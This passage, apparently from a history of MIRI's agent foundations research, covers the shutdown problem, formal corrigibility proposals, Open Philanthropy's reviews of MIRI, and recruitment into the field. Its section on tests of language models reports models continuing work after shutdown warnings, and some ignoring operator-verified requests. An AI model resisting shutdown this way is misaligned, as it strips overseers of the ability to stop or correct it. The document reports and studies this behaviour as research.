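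Thorstad thought Thornley's theorems did not establish that likelihood. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down gives an agent new evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also care about the request itself. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but doubted that anyone could verify that the dislike was strong and general enough. They disagree mostly about how much a trained system will care about people, which the theorems do not address.

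In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to work out whether training would produce an agent that avoids shutdown. They assumed that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have performed perfectly in training. Suppose that, in a new situation, it can either shut down or move to states that it can revisit indefinitely. Take any goal that makes shutdown the best choice, and exchange the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. Under the resulting goal, shutdown is worse than moving to that state, provided the agent cares enough about the future. With nine such states, at most one goal in ten favours shutdown.

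Thorstad rejected the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. That assumption implies that a system trained not to steal garden snakes is no more likely than chance to leave an albino snake alone, but trained systems generalize from familiar cases to similar new ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that knowing how an agent would behave under most altered versions of its goals reveals little about the agent itself.

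### Other formal proposals

One way to remove an incentive to resist shutdown is to make shutdown the goal. Goldstein and Robinson argued in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) that if such a system escaped human control, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. Its designers would have to keep the off switch out of its reach until it had done something useful. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson considered that problem less serious.

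*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method closer to utility indifference. An agent that accepts a change to its goal receives the reward it predicts it would have received if it had blocked the change without any loss. The method can be applied to any goal, including a mistaken one, which the off-switch game does not allow. It meets the 2015 conditions about the button and normal operation, but needs an extension to cover new agents.

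*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives up the single goal and ranks obedience to shutdown above the agent's ordinary task. Its guarantees depend on people being vigilant enough to intervene when they should. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines ideas from Berkeley and Thornley, and treats the shutdown instruction as information a person gives the machine about their preferences. Like the off-switch game, it assumes the machine's objective is to satisfy those preferences. The 2015 starting point was an ordinary utility maximizer with a possibly mistaken goal. None of these proposals makes such an agent corrigible without adding an assumption or changing the agent.

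### Tests on language models

Researchers can now test shutdown behaviour directly. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 percent.

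Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attributed the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. When they told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to explain if the models were trying to preserve themselves. Thorstad added that the original test involved no serious harm and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model. Schlatter's results show that models sometimes put a task ahead of a shutdown warning, but they are weak evidence of a general drive to survive.

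*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test that Thornley helped design, removed some of the ambiguity. It inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished programming work, and the models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorized operator. In 63,000 trials with seven models, the overall rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 percent across three sets of tasks. The highest rate for a single model on any set was 11.7 percent, for the open-weights Qwen 3.8 27B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 percent on any set.

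In the sessions recorded from real developers, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said the task took priority or was nearly finished, and others still called the request suspicious. These stated reasons may not be what caused the models' behaviour.

In runs without signatures, Qwen's rate on one set of tasks rose to 47.5 percent, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 percent. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorized shutdown requests in files the models had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 unauthorized ones, while Qwen stopped for none. A system that obeys every shutdown request is easy to sabotage. The 2015 model leaves out this difficulty because its agent never has to work out who pressed the button.

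The test measured only what models did after a request arrived. An agent that persuaded its operator never to make one would get a perfect score. The models also pursued goals from their instructions, so the results do not show how a system would defend a goal it had acquired in training, which was the case that concerned Soares and colleagues.

### Why the problem spread

The shutdown problem attracted more outside researchers than trust between successive agents or logical uncertainty did. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy singled out corrigibility and value specification as the parts of the agenda that had won academic interest. One reason is that people can understand the shutdown problem without the rest of the agenda. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing had already talked about turning off the power to a thinking machine. To understand the obstacle to trust between successive agents,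 a reader has to know Löb's theorem and be willing to imagine agents that act on proofs.

Researchers in two fields could also study the problem with methods they already had. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, shutdown is a state that the agent cannot leave. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 model by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter in which an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere else goes straight to that state. Also in 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind studied learning systems that people can interrupt without teaching them to avoid interruption. Philosophers had long written about incomplete preferences, and Thornley gave them a reason to apply that work. He called his work "constructive decision theory", the study of how people want artificial agents to choose, and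 published it in *Philosophical Studies*.

The shutdown problem became testable later, when language models began to carry out long tasks. Experimenters can measure how often a model stops when asked, but they have no comparable test for whether a system has the right account of logical counterfactuals.

MIRI contributed directly to some of this spread. Wängberg and colleagues, including Hutter, began their study of the off-switch game at a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings that MIRI supported. Most outside researchers, however, worked on the problem without adopting the proposed solution. The Berkeley group replaced a fixed utility function with uncertainty about a person's preferences, and Thornley replaced complete preferences with incomplete ones. Biyani and colleagues cited the 2015 paper for its statement of the problem, but their experiment did not use its mathematics.

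## The Open Philanthropy review of 2016 and 2017

Corrigibility attracted outside researchers, but few people outside MIRI could judge highly reliable agent design, the core of the 2014 agenda. Open Philanthropy had this problem in 2016, when it was considering a large grant to MIRI. Its staff had talked with MIRI for years but still found the research hard to assess, because MIRI worked outside academia on questions that often belonged to no single field. They therefore organized a review of the research.

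### How the review worked

MIRI put forward five papers or results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, because the grant would mostly pay for more hires. This also reduced the chance of including work by Paul Christiano, a reviewer who had collaborated with MIRI. Four were on logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Vanessa Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors*, and logical induction. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on the theorem prover HOL. None were on decision theory or corrigibility.

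Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, all machine learning researchers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers, but only one of them reviewed the HOL paper, because few people had the right background.

Logical induction had no external reviewer. MIRI had not yet written up the result and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for risks from advanced AI, heard a presentation and wrote reviews. The result received the least outside scrutiny of the five, although MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for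 a day to compare their impressions.

### What the reviewers found

The reviewers considered most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper the clear exception. *Optimal Predictors* received very mixed reviews. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would be much faster.

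Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that a paper could be technically difficult without being very relevant to safety. The external reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work he or she knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research.

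The reviews of "Inductive Coherence" raised what later became the main objection to logical induction, that its guarantees apply only in the long run. One adviser thought this made the paper's result potentially unsafe, because a system that met the paper's condition could still, when it had to act, be certain of something it had not proved.

The two external reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" disagreed about how hard its main results were to derive. One thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The other thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct argument. The second reviewer also found gaps in the proofs, but suspected they could be repaired.

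The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Transformative AI here means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the research could have significant value if MIRI pursued them well.

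### The grant of 2016

Open Philanthropy recommended a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI, whose annual budget was then about $2 million. It declined to recommend $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its staff thought they could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI a grant at all had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Some of them had also begun a second agenda closer to machine learning. Open Philanthropy wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in the field, and it was unsure of its verdict. Christiano had thought about the subject longer than the other advisers and was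 also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. His optimism might have come from understanding the problem better, but people who already find a problem promising are also more likely to spend years on it.

The staff had reservations about MIRI's conduct as well as its research. They thought its undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. They also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and very little practical experience with machine learning.

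### Soares's predictions and replies

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation, asked MIRI to predict the results. Soares gave these probabilities for the external reviewers' opinions:

| Paper | Bad | Indifferent | Good | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither external reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both external reviewers were critical |
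| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | The external reviewer was favourable |

His prediction about the HOL paper was the least accurate. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" after the reviewer found gaps in it, and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Otherwise the reviews were about as unenthusiastic as he had expected. He gave a different paper, on the grain of truth problem, at least a 40 percent chance of a good reception, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria for the review.

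MIRI had warned that, without time for much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, a bad review was weak evidence against the work. Suppose reviewers dislike valuable work of this kind 80 percent of the time and worthless work 90 percent of the time. A funder who starts at even odds should still give the work a 47 percent chance of being valuable after a bad review. But a research group that always argued this way could never learn from outsiders that it had failed. The praise for the HOL paper also suggests that reviewers could recognize good work by MIRI when it fell within a field they knew.

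Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether difficulty was the right measure. In comments written before the reviews, he argued that progress in AI safety mainly consisted of stating problems clearly. For example, Armstrong's first version of utility indifference failed completely, but people learned from it that the off switch was an open problem. Yudkowsky expected techniques that worked to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took hard proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. By this standard, the time a graduate student would need to reproduce a theorem doesn't measure most of the theorem's value. Outsiders would also struggle to apply the standard, because a trivial idea and a deep but simple one can look the same until someone uses them.

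Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He did not find either "Inductive Coherence" or "Asymptotic Convergence" particularly compelling on its own, but he thought they were valuable because the conflict between them had led to logical induction. When a reviewer complained that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", he answered that they deliberately chose questions that did not suit established methods, since some deep problems might be easy but neglected for that reason. He also thought that choosing which problems to pursue depended on mathematical intuition, which was very hard to pass on. He hoped that a record of solved problems would eventually make that intuition easier to judge.

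One reviewer, an expert in a neighbouring field, knew the standard tools well but missed why MIRI thought they did not apply. The reviewer asked why "Asymptotic Convergence" had ignored a standard method that averages several forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares replied that the paper had constructed an example to defeat that method. Outcomes arrive in batches, and a coin toss decides whether a whole batch consists of ones or zeros. After a batch of ones, the method gives more weight to a forecaster that always predicts one, although the next batch is just as likely to be zeros. The same reviewer had found the gaps in the proof, though, so their expertise was useful for checking the mathematics.

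The reviewers were less well placed to judge relevance, which depended on what future AI systems would be like. The four advisers had thought about this more than most machine learning researchers had, but they had their own research programmes. As MIRI (2016) noted, all four had just co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on risks in machine learning systems. The field was so small that almost anyone qualified to judge the agenda had either worked with MIRI or chosen a different approach.

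### Dewey's assessment

Dewey published his own view of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He accepted most of MIRI's premises and agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory, but doubted that this kind of theory would help prevent catastrophic design mistakes.

He described its goal as a "complete axiomatic" account of reasoning, a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning, chosen because the axioms or their consequences are desirable. He had found no case in which anyone had used such an account to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. He acknowledged that this might be because too few people had tried. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI promised.

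Dewey also worried that any practical approximation would lose the properties that made the theory attractive. For example, someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction without learning anything useful about how the network works or fails. He put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25 percent.

His second reservation was that few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI's unusual writing style and its position outside academia might explain some of this, but researchers had taken up its ideas on corrigibility and value specification despite the same obstacles. The reviewers had also described the papers accurately and praised the HOL paper, which makes it less likely that they were simply prejudiced against MIRI.

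Dewey himself supplied the best counterexample, MIRI's decision theory. He thought it was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because the few philosophers he knew to have studied it seriously thought so. Yet it had won few supporters among professional philosophers, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He did not explain AI researchers' lack of support the same way, because he knew of no comparable group of experts who had studied the rest of the work closely and endorsed it. His argument therefore depended heavily on the opinions of the four advisers, whom he considered among the best-qualified outsiders.

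Because of these two reservations, he saw about a 20 percent chance that the work would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming that it matured and that little other alignment research took place. He lowered the estimate to about 10 percent after taking other research into account. He was particularly hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that match human examples or that humans approve of, an approach he based largely on Christiano's writing. If humans approved each step of a system's reasoning, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of approved steps.

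Christiano had argued that such a system could work with an imperfect understanding of people. Even a vague understanding would tell it that its user would not approve of being killed. A system that started anywhere near the right answer would ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would help it correct its remaining errors. Dewey thought that if this approach worked, highly reliable agent design would have little left to contribute. He was about 75 percent confident that other research of this kind was more promising, but acknowledged that learned rules of reasoning might be harder to align in systems far more capable than people.

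Dewey thought a 10 percent chance that the work would help significantly was still enough to justify some funding. Other AI researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, so a grant could make a real difference, and MIRI could expand quickly if it had the money. Dewey also respected MIRI's researchers and thought he should give their view more than a 1 percent chance of being closer to the truth than his. But work with so few supporters would do less to bring new people into AI safety. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to show whether the research was more important than it seemed, and he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

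### Soares's answer

Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as penalties for complexity and searches through possible actions. He thought the work of Shannon and Turing, and probability theory's role in machine learning, were better examples of useful theory. He also thought it would be difficult to improvise a way of directing a system's reasoning late in its development, and that designers without the theory would have to rely more on guesswork.

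Soares and Dewey had trouble agreeing even on how MIRI chose its problems. Soares said his colleagues often focused on types of failure that were easy to foresee, such as a system having an incentive to mislead its programmers. But he then said they worked on logical uncertainty to help people understand AI systems in general, not to prevent any particular failure. Dewey found this confusing and asked for examples of failures that the research would address. Soares answered that there was usually no simple link between an open problem and a failure.

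They had misunderstood each other in a similar way during the 2016 review. Dewey had asked which specific failure would occur if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly and later regretted not saying at once that MIRI didn't choose problems that way. A summary Dewey wrote midway through the review showed many other misunderstandings, for which Soares blamed himself. A critic in the online discussion of MIRI's 2016 fundraiser was harsher, arguing that if MIRI could not persuade Dewey, who had worked with it before and had spent 100 hours on the question, it had little hope of persuading the wider AI community.

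Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's in Dewey's comparison only because fewer people had examined it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. It is easier to find objections to a mature proposal than to a new one, so Dewey's 75 percent may have been too high, though this does not address Dewey's doubts about whether MIRI's theory would apply.

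### The renewal of 2017

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, sooner than it had planned to reconsider large-scale support. The $1.25 million a year was close to the amount it had declined to give in 2016. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere.

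Logical induction was one of two main reasons for the change. A machine learning researcher had reviewed it very favourably. The reviewer had an outstanding reputation in the field, was interested in AI safety and was rated highly by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. In 2016, the staff had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had since made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement.

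On balance, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research after considering its advisers' arguments. The favourable review mainly strengthened the case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, and Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant to another lab on that basis alone. One expert's enthusiasm is limited evidence, especially when a funder has consulted many experts, but if the expert is well informed and the possible benefit is very large, it can justify a grant even when most reviewers are unconvinced.

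The critic from the fundraiser discussion had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. He lost, and the winner had him give the money to MIRI. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, although it saw the arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before.

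## Recruitment and the number of researchers

Open Philanthropy's grants could pay for new researchers, but MIRI still had to find them. It had no students and granted no degrees, so it looked for people who already knew enough mathematics and tried to interest them in its problems.

### Workshops, local groups and summer courses

At first MIRI recruited mainly through research workshops, where outside mathematicians worked with its staff on open problems. Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire both co-wrote the paper on programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma before joining the staff. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Fallenstein and Nate Soares started in April 2014 and LaVictoire in March 2015. MIRI held only one research workshop in 2014, to give its researchers more time to write up results and recruit.

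In May 2014 MIRI launched MIRIx, a programme of local groups. It offered to pay mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers to organize their own workshops (MIRI 2014). A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers over snacks, or several days of work on a single problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting or had one join by Skype. By March 2015, 14 groups were active. MIRI discontinued the programme in 2024.

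The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford hosted another MIRIx workshop and named eight people who attended, including Paul Christiano, Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who all later took part in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI. These three had discussed the agenda with people who worked on it, so a lack of exposure does not explain why none of them made it his main work.

In 2015 MIRI also set up the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website for technical notes. The AI Alignment Forum, which covers every approach to alignment, replaced it three years later.

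The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was the most intensive recruitment route. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. The first course, in July 2015, lasted three weeks and was free to those invited. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers came from it. CFAR had planned to go ahead only if it found at least 14 good participants, so probably no more than about one in five joined MIRI. Three was still a good result for MIRI, which had hired two research fellows in 2014.

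The 2016 course lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors. The fifth took place in August 2019. According to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019), it combined CFAR's material with a broad introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of research alongside MIRI's staff.

Some researchers came by other routes. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave MIRI $250,000 over three years for workshops and a few person-years of research. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* also describes a separate grant of $227,212 to Owain Evans at Oxford, for algorithms that learn people's preferences even when people act irrationally. Jessica Taylor was to collaborate on that project and become a MIRI research fellow at the end of the summer. The project was closer to machine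 learning than most of highly reliable agent design was. In 2016 Taylor was the first author of MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning systems.

Later mentorship schemes served the whole field. The largest, MATS, began in 2021 and matches newcomers with mentors from many research programmes, so agent foundations had to compete there for newcomers with approaches that had more mentors and jobs.

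### How many people worked on it

The most detailed count of the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed 70 organizations that do technical AI safety research and estimated the full-time equivalents at each, counting two half-time researchers as one. For each estimate, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. His total for 2025 was 604, about twice the 300 he had estimated for 2022.

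McAleese put MIRI at 10 full-time equivalents but marked its technical work as closed in 2024, so his total of 604 excludes those 10. He listed MIRI again among non-technical organizations, with five people working on advocacy. The three active organizations left in his agent foundations category were Dovetail (five people), Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL (two), and Orthogonal (one). Their eight people made up 1.3 percent of the total.

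McAleese's figures can't show how the number of researchers changed over time, because he assumed each organization had always been its current size. He therefore counts ten researchers at MIRI even in 2010, when his graphs begin. A commenter who had been around in 2015 thought his figure of about 50 for the whole field that year was too high and guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed. MIRI's records of hiring one or two people at a time suggest its research staff grew slowly from a very small number.

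The count also leaves out most people who work alone, and it assigns each organization to a single category. For example, all 40 safety researchers McAleese attributed to Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has teams working on other safety problems. McAleese listed Vincent Conitzer's group under multi-agent alignment, although Conitzer helped extend logical induction from beliefs to actions.

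Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the field by research agenda instead of by employer. It covers the year to November 2025, and gives these figures for some of the agendas:

| Agenda | Full-time equivalents | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | No estimate | 10 |
| Tiling agents (trust in successors) | 1–10 | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy's programme) | 3 | 6 |
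| Natural abstractions (a theory of concepts that different minds share) | 1–10 | 10 |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a network's activity into simple features) | 50–100 | 44 |

Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, relied on public information, and did not explain how it estimated the number of people. It acknowledged that it mostly captured work that was already easy to recognize and write up, which probably disadvantages agent foundations more than interpretability. The agent foundations entry names eight people but omits Cole Wyeth, who wrote or co-wrote four of the works it lists.

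The same person can appear under several agendas, so the figures do not add up to a reliable total. They do suggest an upper limit of 32, which is nine people plus the highest estimates for the three related agendas. Probably no more than a few dozen people worked on agent foundations in 2025, even in the broad sense of the term.

### Barriers to entry

Alex Altair began independent research in 2022 and wrote *My research agenda in agent foundations* after about a year. He compared his position to the beginning of a PhD, but he had no advisers or teammates.

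The mathematics was an obvious barrier. Altair put his own level at about halfway through the first semester of graduate school. He said he was inclined to learn all of mathematics before trying any research, which would have meant never starting, so he decided to work on problems first and study a subject only after he had needed it several times. He began with some probability theory and theory of computation. His questions then led him to dynamical systems, the study of how states change over time, which was almost entirely new to him. None of these subjects requires the provability logic behind Löb's theorem. Many people have graduate training in mathematics, so the level alone cannot explain why there were so few researchers. A newcomer also had to work out which mathematics would be useful, and no textbook or course could settle that.

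Experienced mentors could have helped, but there were very few. In early 2015 MIRI supported 14 local groups but had only a handful of research staff, and a group might meet one of them once. Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought that a supervised graduate student would make much faster progress than an unsupervised one. Altair kept a log of how he spent his time, because nobody else would notice if he spent weeks reading and produced nothing. MIRI later kept much of its new research private, which made it even harder to learn from the most experienced researchers.

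Universities offered no obvious alternative. McAleese listed more than a dozen university groups, none of them in his agent foundations category. A student could still find a supervisor in logic, game theory or philosophy if the project also made sense in that field. Otherwise, researchers had to work at one of a few small nonprofits or live on grants. Such grants provided little security. The $250,000 from the Future of Life Institute, for example, had to cover workshops as well as research for three years.

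Much of the work appeared as forum posts. Altair could publish a research plan without a degree or a reviewer's approval and get detailed criticism in reply. But an academic who needs publications to get a job gains much less from a post, and may never see other people's posts. Publishing in journals was not enough to attract people either, as the reception of functional decision theory among philosophers showed.

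Newcomers also had few problems they could expect to finish. Altair's list included how to define optimization formally, how to measure it inside a system, and how to tell whether a machine learning system contains an agent. He expected even incremental results to take years. He hoped to have enough for a paper by the end of his third year, though perhaps not one that would attract attention, and a substantial body of results by the end of his sixth. People finished projects sooner when they could start from a precise model that already existed. Wängberg and colleagues could analyse the off-switch game because the Berkeley group had defined it, and Wyeth's theorems about embedded agents started from AIXI.

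Experiments might have given newcomers an earlier sign of whether they were on the right track, but Altair was unsure what role experiments could play. He thought that if he ran one at that point, it would be because scientists are supposed to, not because he believed it would help. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), he suggested that many people do not "get" the field because it studies agents, which exist in the real world, with almost entirely mathematical methods. Critics reply that without experiments nobody can know whether the mathematics describes any real agent.

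One commenter on Altair's research plan thought agent foundations was probably important but worried that nobody could tell whether they were making real progress. Another replied that demanding quick feedback would push people towards easy questions, and pointed out that Einstein noticed a puzzle about light at 16 and needed about ten years to turn it into a theory. The example shows that slow work can succeed, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to spend ten years on a question, because a researcher who was getting nowhere would have the same experience for most of that time.

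The evidence that MIRI's reputation deterred researchers is less direct. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's communication had put off machine learning researchers, but this was a funder's impression, and it came with a largely unenthusiastic review of MIRI's papers. Researchers who stayed away may have disliked MIRI's reputation or agreed with the reviewers. The reputation did not keep everyone out, since the 2016 summer course attracted assistant professors.

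Even people committed to agent foundations did not always recommend it. Altair thought one more person would do more good by helping slow AI development than by joining his field. He stayed because he thought he was unusually well suited to theory. He also wished someone would write a better explanation of what agent foundations is and why it is valuable. He had little interest in functional decision theory or game theory, two of MIRI's main subjects, and left them out of his plan. He later ran a fellowship at Dovetail that gave newcomers some of the support he had lacked.

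### Comparison with interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. A beginner can download a small open-weights model, change part of it and see within days whether its behaviour changes as expected. Altair contrasted interpretability, which has observable phenomena that nobody can yet explain, with his own attempt to clarify a danger that did not yet exist. The ten interpretability organizations McAleese listed had 122 full-time equivalents in 2025, about 15 times as many as the active agent foundations organizations. Goodfire, a company founded in 2024, had 29 of them.

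Easier first projects explain only part of this difference. Anthropic alone accounted for 40 of the 122, and companies that build or sell AI systems have their own reasons to pay people to understand those systems. A beginner in interpretability could therefore expect quicker results and a better chance of a job.

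## MIRI's withdrawal from agent foundations, 2017 to 2024

No company had a commercial reason to pay for agent foundations, so the field depended heavily on what MIRI chose to support. MIRI had changed course before. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about clear thinking and risks to humanity's survival. Technical research became its main goal in 2013, according to MIRI (2016), and for the next three years that mostly meant agent foundations.

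### A machine learning agenda, 2016 to 2017

Half of MIRI's research team moved to a second agenda in May 2016. The 2014 agenda took no position on how advanced AI would work. After several years of progress in deep learning, MIRI (2016) wanted to know what would follow if advanced AI could be built with techniques like those already in use. Jessica Taylor led the work, with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch.

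MIRI's researchers started with eight problems. In one, a system learns to recognize tanks from photographs, but all its training photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days. The system should notice that these examples do not settle how to classify a tank in sunshine, and ask its operators. In another, a system that has studied 100 burritos should make more of them without making odd ones, such as tiny burritos that cost less to produce. MIRI expected this work to suit collaboration with machine learning researchers better than work on logical uncertainty did.

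MIRI cut back the AAMLS agenda in 2017. It explained in *2017 in Review* (2018) that staff had found the agenda's problems less obviously tractable than their other work, and that the researchers responsible had left for other projects on good terms. Taylor had come to think in early 2016 that safety researchers should pay more attention to machine learning, and she confirmed in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that she had stopped too. Only a handful of people had tried the problems, and only for a short time, so their departure is weak evidence about whether the problems were soluble. But the cutback left MIRI without the programme that outsiders could most easily have joined.

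### The engineering push of 2017

Meanwhile, over a year or two, MIRI's senior staff had come to think it more likely that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of intellectual tasks, before 2035. They still put a medium-to-high probability on this not happening. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. If AGI came sooner, slow research was less likely to produce results in time. MIRI began private exploratory work and looked for software engineers to test ideas quickly.

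MIRI did not make this change because agent foundations had stalled, at least by its own reckoning. Each year its staff scored their public results from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress):

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017, predicted | 2017, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Embedded world-models, including logical uncertainty | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Robust delegation, including trust in successors | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

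MIRI gave these ratings to its own work. Nate Soares, who made the predictions, expected fewer public results in 2017 partly because his colleagues would spend fewer hours on them. MIRI could also afford to do both kinds of research. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and spent less than $2.1 million. Cryptocurrency donations made up 42 percent of the money raised.

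Soares described the new work in general terms in MIRI's *2018 Update*. In the most ambitious strand, MIRI sought a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, which adjusts the network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a method that applied as broadly but whose results people could understand and align from the start. Its researchers also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and ran experiments on particular alignment problems. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language suited to an approach based on formal logic. They did not expect their methods to compete with machine learning on ordinary tasks such as sorting pictures of cats.

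The new directions also seemed likely to make recruiting easier. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, while the new work could use good engineers from many backgrounds. The new work gave researchers clearer signs of what to try next, so new staff no longer had to share MIRI's taste in problems so closely. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports three new research staff, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and a forecast of six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

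MIRI continued its work on agent foundations alongside the new projects, and Soares still called it a major focus. He thought both addressed the same confusions from different angles, and warned that anyone not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory would probably not like the new work either.

### Private by default

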